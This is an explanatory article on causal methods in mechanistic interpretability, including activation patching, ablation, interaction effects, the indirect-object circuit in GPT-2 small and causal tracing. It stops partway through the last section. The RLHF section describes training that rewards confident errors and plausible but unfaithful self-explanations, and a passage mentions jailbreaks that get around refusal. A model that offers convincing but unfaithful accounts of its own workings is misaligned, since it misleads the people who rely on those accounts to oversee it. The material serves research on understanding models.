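# Causal explanations of model behaviour and whether people can understand them

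## What it means to explain an output by intervening on a model

A causal explanation of a neural network's output states which internal parts of the network would change that output if altered, and how. To find these parts, researchers run the network, overwrite some of the numbers it computes along the way, let the computation finish, and compare the result with the output of an unaltered run. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to describe trained networks, chiefly large language models, as algorithms that a person could follow. Such an experiment can establish that a part of the network matters for an output, but people may still not understand why it matters.

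*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that we already have all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. With the weights and the code, anyone with a computer can list every multiplication that led to a given word. They can also change any value in that list and recompute to learn exactly what difference it makes. People who study brains, economies or the weather can neither measure nor set the small-scale variables exactly. Geiger and colleagues are optimistic because of this contrast, since it means researchers can test claims about a network's structure with very strict experiments.

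The trouble is that the list explains nothing to a person. A post from the Stanford AI Lab grants that a teacher can walk a class through the operations one by one, and that this is a valuable kind of explanation. It is no help to someone who wants to know whether the model treats groups fairly or is safe to deploy. For a small network that adds three numbers, a helpful answer might run: it adds the first two, stores the sum, and then adds the third. A person can use that. It may also be false, because the network could reach the right totals by another route, so somebody has to test it against the internals. (Causal abstraction is the formal theory of when a short account of this kind counts as a true simplification of the long one.)

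A shorter explanation can be as real as the long list. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) makes a comparison with biology, where a neuron's firing is a simple step in one explanation and, one level down, is itself explained by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both explanations describe mechanisms. Which one a researcher should use depends on the purpose, so on this view two researchers with different aims may rightly divide the same network into different parts.

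### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every token position. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms the vector at one position without drawing on the others. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) sets out the update in two steps. Without the normalisation terms, and with h for the vector that enters the layer at position i and h′ for the vector that leaves it, they are:

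aᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

h′ᵢ = aᵢ + MLP(aᵢ)

The plus signs show that the heads and the MLP add to the vector rather than replace it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. It carries information past each component, so a late layer can use what an early layer added even if the layers between contributed nothing. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. Because the stream is a sum, a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives this as a reason to measure effects in logits.

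An activation is a vector that the network computes at one layer and position while processing an input. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a direction in activation space.

### Activation patching

The standard experiment replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this by asking how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher picks a second prompt that differs in one respect, "The Louvre is in", and a set of activations to test, such as the output of one MLP layer. She runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves those activations. Then she runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing the same activations with the saved ones, and the later layers compute from the altered values. She reads the logits for "Rome"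 and "Paris", which usually fall between their values in the two unpatched runs. If the logit for "Paris" has risen a lot, the layer carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Repeating the procedure for every MLP layer shows where the difference between the landmarks affects the answer.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a sweep of this kind on OLMo-2-13B, an open language model. The prompt was "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the saved activations came from the same text with "linguist" in place of "actor". The patch that changed the answer was at the subject noun in early layers and at the final token in late layers. This suggests that the network first holds the subject's identity at the noun and later moves it to the final token, where the next word is predicted.

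The question "Why did the model output 'Rome'?" has no single answer until someone specifies the alternative, which is the role of the second prompt (called the corrupted prompt when the first is called clean). An activation in the Colosseum run reflects many facts at once: the text is in English, the landmark is the Colosseum, and the sentence concerns a location. Patching from the Louvre prompt changes the landmark and holds the rest fixed, so it explains why the model produced "Rome" rather than "Paris". Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds where the model represents the language of the prompt, and may not affect its recall of the fact. If both prompts name the Colosseum but one asks for its city and the other for its country, patching finds the parts of the model that select which attribute to retrieve.

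Patching also misses any component that does the same thing on both prompts, whichever pair is chosen. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these will find components that respond to the person, but not one that represents that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for a country.

To put a number on an effect, researchers commonly use the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of its rival. Take the Colosseum prompt as clean and the Louvre prompt as corrupted, and this time copy from the clean run into the corrupted one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the result as follows, where LD is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris":

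score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and that patching one layer brings it to 2.5. The score is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, so the patch closed three quarters of the gap between the two runs. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour.

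The logit difference is a better measure than probability. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability of the answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can also mislead. The model's top answer in the corrupted run is "Paris", so a patch that only damages the model will lower the "Paris" logit and raise the difference, even though it has restored no information about Rome. Looking at the two logits separately guards against this mistake.

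How researchers corrupt the prompt can also change the result. Instead of swapping the landmark, some add random noise to the vectors of the words that name it. Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, with 145 pairs of factual prompts, patching five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effects rose to a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped words, the peak almost disappeared. Over a range of window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states that ordinary text never produces. They offer tentative evidence for this and recommend swapping words. Whether or not they are right, a patching effect is relative to the corruption used, so a claim that some layer "stores" a fact needs to hold under more than one kind of corruption.

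### Noising and denoising

In denoising, the researcher copies clean activations into the corrupted run and looks for patches that restore the behaviour. In noising, she copies corrupted activations into the clean run and looks for patches that break it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two are not mirror images, using a circuit of three components in which only C connects to the output and C depends on A and B. A and B are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run.

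| Circuit | Denoise A alone | Noise A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | B stays off, so C stays off: no effect | C switches off: the behaviour breaks |
| C = A OR B | C switches on: the behaviour returns | B stays on, so C stays on: no effect |

The same holds for B. A researcher who only denoised an AND circuit, or only noised an OR circuit, would find that C matters but miss that A and B do too. Patching scores also don't measure each component's share of the output. In the OR circuit, denoising A and denoising B each score 1, which adds up to 2. In the AND circuit, each scores 0 although the output depends on both. Real transformers have parts arranged in both ways, including backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. Such interactions complicate the analysis of the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small.

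Denoising can also overstate the importance of a late component. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head and one neuron. The head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron, in the next layer, responds to the mixture and raises the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the right answer, because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's contribution. The patch is sufficient even though the model also needs the head. Noising, by contrast, identifies the head, the neuron and both word vectors.

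Ablation is similar to patching but less precise. The researcher replaces an activation with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and checks how the output changes. If the component carried information about the language, the landmark and the topic, ablation removes all three, so the researcher cannot tell which one the output depended on. Zero also has no special meaning inside a network, and an ablated model tends to be further from its normal states than a patched one.

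Path patching is more precise than ordinary patching because it sends the altered activation to only one chosen component, not to everything downstream. This lets a researcher tell whether component A affects the output through component B, or affects it directly while B takes input from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

The remaining variant, attribution patching, saves computing time. A full sweep needs a run for every component, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, estimate that the largest models would need millions to billions of runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects in a small, fixed number of runs by multiplying the change that a patch would make to each activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. These estimates are poor when the change is large and the output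 does not respond linearly, and the method misses some components that have real effects. Kramár and colleagues use it to shortlist components for exact patching.

None of these tests is enough on its own to support a claim about a circuit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect also appears on prompts that weren't used to find the circuit. Even with all four results, a second circuit could do the same job.

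### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) glosses these as seeing, doing and imagining. What a symptom indicates about a disease is a question of association, P(y | x). Whether an aspirin will cure a headache is a question of intervention, P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that somebody sets x rather than just observing it. Whether a headache that has gone would have gone without the aspirin is a counterfactual question. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that interventional questions are typically about the future and counterfactual ones about the past, and that information from a lower level cannot answer a question at a higher one.

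*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request. Suppose a researcher records activations at one layer and finds that they predict whether the model will refuse. This is association. It shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer produces refusals, since an earlier layer might encode something else that drives both the activations and the behaviour.

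Now suppose she sets the activations at that layer to a chosen value and the refusal rate changes. She can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions she tested, but not that she has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks (prompts built to get around refusal). The counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that jailbroke it. An answer holds for that one run and doesn't show whether the same change would work on other inputs.

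Joshi and colleagues place activation patching at the level of intervention rather than counterfactuals. In Pearl's recipe, computing a counterfactual requires inferring the hidden factors that produced the observed run, making a change, and recomputing with those factors held fixed. Patching only makes the change. This classification conflicts with the usual vocabulary. Heimersheim and Nanda say that noising reveals which activations are necessary for a behaviour, whereas Joshi and colleagues treat necessity on a given input as a counterfactual claim, and combining noising and denoising as one practical step towards it.

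One objection is that this distinction between patching and counterfactuals is too strict for a transformer processing a prompt, which has no hidden factors. The weights and the input are on record, and the same input gives the same logits, so rerunning the model with one activation replaced seems to yield exactly the logits that would have resulted. Joshi and colleagues themselves list when the two coincide as an open question. They clearly differ when tokens are sampled. A chat model usually picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so an edited model may write a different sentence because of the edit or because of the random draw. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) separates these two causes. It treats each pick as adding a random number to every logit and choosing the token with the largest sum, infers random numbers that fit the sentence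 the model actually wrote, and reuses them in the edited model.

The objection seems right for the logits of a single run, and a patch does show what they would have been if the vector had been different. But a patch alone does not support a counterfactual about a concept, such as "Had the model taken the landmark to be the Louvre, it would have answered Paris." That claim assumes that the patched vector holds the landmark's identity and nothing else that matters, which the patch does not establish.

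Papers in the field often blur these levels. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half can be read as claiming more than the evidence supports, for example when a paper presents a patching result as proof that a layer "encodes" something or that the researchers have found "the" circuit. A language model did the main annotation, and a check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction. The figure of about half depends on reading ordinary verbs as causal claims, and Joshi and colleagues admit that such wording may be mere convention, so the figure measures loose wording rather than wrong results.

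### Faithful, plausible and useful explanations

A reader may find a sound, carefully worded causal claim unconvincing, or be unable to do anything with it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

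An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly led to its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and so make better decisions, even though every explanation is false. Users' better decisions are therefore no evidence that an explanation is true of the model.

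People cannot check whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so people's ratings measure plausibility instead. Interventions are appealing in large part because whether altering an activation changes the output does not depend on anyone's opinion. But an intervention tests only a stated prediction under stated conditions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all current tests of faithfulness as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary between tasks and models.

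One result suggests that more faithful explanations may also tend to be more plausible. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used activation patching to score the faithfulness of language models' written explanations, had GPT-4o rate their plausibility, and found a positive correlation on two datasets. The sample was small, as the paper notes, and plausibility was judged by another language model rather than by people. Larger models also tended to write better explanations, so the correlation may partly reflect general capability. A correlation across models also gives a reader little help in deciding whether a particular convincing explanation is faithful.

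Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model, so it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs. They ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness rather than expect any explanation to be strictly faithful. Together with the puzzle of Geiger and colleagues, this implies that every account short enough to read loses some accuracy, since the only complete account is the list of multiplications, which nobody can use.

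### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

One way to get explanations that people can follow is to ask people which ones they prefer and train the model to produce those. Developers already train chat models this way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers then fit a second network, the reward model, to these judgements. It usually gives each response a number r, and the probability that raters prefer response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce responses with a high reward, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. No step in this process measures quality directly. Raters choose what looks good to them in the time they have, the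 reward model approximates their choices, and training pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. A confident error that raters fail to notice gets as high a reward as a correct answer, so training will produce more such errors.

When a model explains its own workings, raters are in an even worse position because they cannot see whether the explanation is faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models already favours plausible self-explanations over faithful ones. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes the difficulty as a mismatch of incentives, since a system whose goal is to convince no longer shares the reader's goal of learning what the model did. Leaving people out avoids this problem but may produce causal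 accounts that no one can read. A possible compromise is to ask readers to predict what the model will do next and score the explanation by whether they are right, since a prediction can fail however much the reader liked the explanation.

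## Completing a sentence with the right name: a circuit in GPT-2 small

Researchers have used interventions to explain how a model does one small task, and a reader can use their explanation to predict the model's answers. The task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". It is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the verb, while John is its subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

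They generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in common English first names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong one's, and it was higher than the wrong one's 99.3% of the time. The model gave the right name an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts its accuracy on the task at roughly 80%, presumably lower than 99.3% because some other word sometimes outscores both names. Wang and colleagues set out to explain why "Mary" gets a higher logit than "John", which is a narrower question than why the model says "Mary".

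### Tracing the answer back from the output

An attention head computes a vector called the query for the position it is updating, and a vector called the key for that position and each earlier one. The better a position's key matches the query, the larger its share of the head's attention, and the shares add up to 1. The head then gathers information (the values) from the positions in proportion to their shares and adds the result to the residual stream. Earlier components can therefore influence a head through its queries, keys or values.

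Wang and colleagues began at the logits and looked for heads that affect them directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input. For this they introduced path patching. Each test compares an ordinary sentence with a copy in which three unrelated names replace the originals, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", so that no name occurs twice. To test whether head A acts directly on head B, they:

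1. ran the model on both sentences and saved all the activations;
2. reran the ordinary sentence with A's output taken from the altered one, holding every other head at its normal output, and saved the input that B would have received;
3. ran the ordinary sentence once more, gave B that saved input, let everything after B recompute, and measured the fall in the logit difference.

Because the other heads stay fixed in the second step, A's change can reach B only through the residual stream and the MLPs.

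Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raised the logit difference (the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero). At the final token, these heads put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads and suspected that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check, they passed the vector for a name through each head's weights and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to.

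Four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers towards "Mary" by altering their queries. When Wang and colleagues patched all four, the name movers shifted attention to the first "John". These S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend mainly to the second "John", and they could be passing on either of two signals: "avoid the name John" or "avoid the position where John first appeared". To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences that changed the name but kept the positions, or kept the name and reversed the positions. The logit difference came out at roughly

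2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name. Position counts for more than twice as much. With both signals reversed, the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

The position signal comes from heads active at the second "John". Some attend back to the first "John". Others, called induction heads, attend to the word after it ("went"), where previous token heads have stored information about the preceding word. Both types add information at the second "John" that the name has already occurred, and where.

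| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", signal the repetition by way of the word after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the final token and turn the name movers away from "John" |
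| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Help to supply the name when the name movers are missing |

These 26 heads make up the circuit. Wang and colleagues claim that it implements a three-step algorithm: find all the names in the text so far, discard any name that occurs more than once, and output the name that is left.

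### Testing the circuit

The paper's three tests evaluate the list of heads, while the evidence for the algorithm comes from the attention patterns and the targeted patches. Agreement with this algorithm is weak evidence by itself, since researchers have got even untrained networks to match it. To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. They averaged within each template to keep the grammar while removing the information about which name was repeated.

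Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the whole model's. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can pass this test and still omit parts that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them to answer. Either circuit alone would score perfectly. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when a researcher removes the same heads from both. For a set of heads K, the incompleteness score is

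|F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. The score stayed small when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or a whole class at once. But when they used a search that added heads to K one at a time to make the score as large as possible, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets that the search found mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common. This is the clearest failure in the paper, because it shows that the model can draw on something outside the 26 heads that nobody had identified.

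The minimality criterion tests whether each head is needed, at least when certain other heads have been removed. Every head passed, but some only narrowly. Removing the name mover 9.9 lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.62 to 2.26. With many related heads already removed, the drop for the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 was from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the model's original score.

Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup heads and with fewer duplicate token and induction heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so it looks better than the full circuit on faithfulness alone. But removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads showed that it was much less complete.

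### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because heads that had contributed a little before now contributed most of it, and the negative heads subtracted less. One negative head, 10.7, even began to add to it. Wang and colleagues guess that the cause is dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so trains the network to work without them.

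Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. It makes an important head look unimportant, because the output barely changes when that head is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about this, because self-repair is usually partial. They cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 0.7 of the lost contribution, leaving about 0.3 for a patching experiment to detect.

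The eight "backup" heads behave quite differently from one another. Four resemble ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, one prefers the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. Wang and colleagues chose them by how much they contributed once the name movers were removed, not by how much their contribution had grown.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the effect of each backup head with the name movers in place and again without them. For three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), the effect hardly changed. Head 10.2, which copies both names, behaved like a backup, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 went from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. The two studies used different methods. Wang and colleagues measured direct effects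 on the logits and replaced activations with averages, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects and used activations from individual sentences. Still, the description "acts only when others are removed" seems to fit just some of the heads called backups.

### Interaction effects

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by removing a whole group of heads that they already understood. Most later studies score heads one at a time, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues asked what such a score measures. For any one component there are four outputs to compare: those of the clean run, the corrupted run, the corrupted run with the component's clean activation (denoising), and the clean run with its corrupted activation (noising). From these they define:

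pure indirect effect = denoised − corrupted

natural indirect effect = clean − noised

interaction = clean − denoised − noised + corrupted

It follows that the natural indirect effect equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. (Usage varies. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect, gave that name to the quantity called "pure" here.)

In an invented example, the clean output is 4, the corrupted output is 0, the denoised output is 1 and the noised output is 1.5. The pure effect is 1 − 0 = 1, the natural effect is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, and the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1.5 + 0 = 1.5. Restoring this head in a corrupted run raises the output by 1, while corrupting it in a clean run lowers the output by 2.5. The difference of 1.5 is the interaction, which depends on the rest of the network also having the clean input.

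The AND and OR circuits described earlier are the simplest cases. If the output is 1 when the circuit is on and 0 when off, the interaction is +1 for each input to the AND circuit and −1 for each input to the OR circuit. Epidemiologists have long studied interactions. In one study that Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite, alcohol appeared to promote infection with a stomach bacterium in younger people and protect against it in older people, so no single number could describe its effect.

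In a transformer, the cause is the residual stream. Patching a head changes what that head adds to the stream and leaves the contributions of earlier layers and of the other heads in its layer as they were, and the later layers then process the sum. If those layers were linear, a given change to the sum would always shift the output by the same amount, whatever else the sum contained, and there would be no interaction. But attention, MLPs and normalisation are all nonlinear, so the effect of the change depends on what is already in the stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues express this exactly:

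interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and H is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the output as a function of the stream. The interaction can still be zero in some cases, such as when the two prompts give the component the same activation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction anywhere in 99 of 129 Tracr models, which are small transformers that researchers compile from a program instead of training. Researchers use Tracr models to check their methods, so those checks may be too easy.

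The formula also implies that the two measures should agree when the prompts are similar, and they do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by each measure and correlated the rankings (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation). When the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, the correlation was 0.919. With three unrelated names it was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, it was 0.15. Researchers who patch the same model on the same sentences could therefore get quite different lists of important heads depending on whether they use noising or denoising.

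These are the average effects of five heads in GPT-2 small, with unrelated names in the corrupted prompt:

| Head | Class | Pure (denoising) | Natural (noising) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

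Noising underestimates the importance of heads that the rest of the network can largely replace. Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads, yet corrupting it in a clean run has an effect of only 0.294, about a ninth as large. This compensation is much greater than the 0.7 that Heimersheim and Nanda had in mind. Denoising shows almost no effect for the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, because a signal that "John" is a repeat is useless in a prompt that contains neither "John" nor "Mary". Noising ranks all nine of these heads in the top 26, while denoising ranks only one of them that high, head 5.5 in 19th place.

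Using similar prompts doesn't solve the problem. When the names are swapped, the two measures nearly agree, but partly because both miss the same heads. Noising with swapped names leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the names are unrelated.

Groups of heads also interact, and whether a group helps or hurts can depend on which other heads are intact. Corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The drop was smaller with all heads corrupted on 860 of 1,000 sentence pairs, so the result was not an artefact of averaging. With the circuit intact, the 118 heads outside it helped, and corrupting them lowered the logit difference by 1.44. With the circuit corrupted, those heads pushed the model towards the wrong name, so corrupting them as well raised the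 logit difference by 1.08.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't take these findings as a refutation of the circuit, and they used the head classes that Wang and colleagues had independently established to check their own results. Heads in the same class mostly had interactions of the same sign, negative for the name movers and positive for the heads that detect repetition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose reporting interaction as a diagnostic. A strongly negative value indicates that a head may have substitutes, so the researcher should try removing heads in groups. A strongly positive value indicates that the head's importance depends on the context, and perhaps on the choice of prompts.

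This seems right, within limits. Three of the heads with negative interactions were the supposed backups that did not respond when the name movers were removed, so a researcher cannot tell from the sign which other heads are involved. Finding out still requires removing heads in combination, and there are far too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2 small was also a favourable case, because its heads have fairly distinct jobs and researchers had already worked out what those jobs were.

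### How scores depend on the method

The 87% faithfulness score depends on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reran it with changes that had seemed minor. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from a single altered sentence instead of an average. It also fell when they ablated heads at every token position, including positions where the circuit uses them. It rose substantially when they cut individual connections instead of replacing a head's whole output. The version closest to the stated hypothesis cuts connections at specific positions. Its median score was well over 100%, so the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did.

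The score also depends on when the averaging is done. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all the sentences and then took the ratio of circuit to model. Miller and colleagues took the ratio for each sentence first and then averaged, which gave much higher scores. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent, because the ratio becomes very large when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. A circuit that matches the model on average may therefore match it poorly on many single sentences, and a person who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer needs the circuit to match on that sentence.

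Some of these choices have a right answer. If the hypothesis specifies connections, for example, the test should cut connections. Other choices change which question the test answers. Every sentence in the dataset calls for a name, so replacing activations with an average over such sentences preserves the information that a name is due, while replacing them with zeros destroys it. A circuit found with zeros would therefore have to include the parts that make the model output a name at all, whereas one found with averages needs only the parts that determine which of the two names it outputs. Miller and colleagues conclude that nobody can define the best circuit for a set of prompts without specifying the ablation. They also compared the methods of seven earlier circuit papers and found that no two were the same.

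The choice of method affects which heads a search finds as well as the final score. Zhang and Nanda tried to rediscover the circuit by patching one head at a time and counting a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. With logit difference as the metric, they found only one of the three name movers, whether they corrupted the prompt with noise or by swapping a name. When they swapped names, they found both negative name movers using logit difference but only one using probability. Under noise, head 0.10 seemed to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. This head is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy word vectors directly, and its usual attention to the first "John" largely disappeared. All the heads that Zhang and Nanda detected belonged to the published circuit, and the errors were mostly omissions.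 This is some reassurance about the list of 26 heads, but it also suggests that a circuit based on a single automatic sweep may be incomplete.

### What the algorithm leaves out

The three-sentence algorithm describes the outcome of the computation better than its method. The network mostly marks the place where "John" first appeared and steers attention away from it, whereas a reader of the algorithm would suppose that it crosses "John" off a list of names. The algorithm also omits the negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model less confident and so limit the penalty in training when it is wrong.

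Neither the algorithm nor the circuit includes the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first layer does little harm, but removing all of those together lowers the average logit difference to −1.1, which means the wrong name gets the higher logit on average. Wang and colleagues don't explain what the MLPs do or why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

These omissions would matter less if the algorithm predicted the model's behaviour on new sentences. Wang and colleagues tested one prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting repeated names, repeating the other name should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model then rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from under 1%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. They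 concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

But when both names are repeated, the algorithm discards both and has nothing left to output, whereas the model was still right about three times in four. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) examined why in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using similar sentences. The model's average logit difference was 2.12, which corresponds to an 89% probability of "Mary" if only the two names are considered. The isolated circuit scored higher, at 2.72. When "Mary" occurred three times, the model scored 1.23 and the circuit 3.17.

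The circuit's high score was an artefact of the test. The test isolated the circuit by cutting every connection outside it, and the original circuit connected only the second "John" to the duplicate token heads. Without input from the second "Mary", those heads could signal only that "John" was repeated, which revealed the right answer. In the intact model, both repeated names reach these heads, and S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between them.

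Nainani and colleagues then searched for a new circuit on the sentences with two repeated names. They found the same 26 heads, with ten additional connections from the second "Mary", even though the algorithm fails on these sentences. The model's choice between the two names seems to depend at least partly on previous token head 2.2, which attends mainly to whichever name came first. Someone who knew about this head could guess that word order matters, whereas someone who knew only the three-sentence description of the algorithm would expect the model to be unable to choose in either order. The model does better when "Mary" comes before "John".

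## Recalling a fact: what a causal effect does not tell

In the sentence about Mary and John, the answer is in the prompt, and GPT-2 small only has to pick between two names. To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model needs a fact that isn't in the prompt and has to come from its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where in the weights such facts are stored. They measured a real causal effect and took it to show both where the model stores facts and where to edit them. Later experiments contradict the conclusion about editing.

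### Causal tracing

Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising. For each fact they ran GPT-2 XL three times:

1. on the ordinary prompt, saving every activation;
2. on the same prompt with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), so that the model usually lost the answer;
3. with the same noise, but with one activation set back to its saved value.

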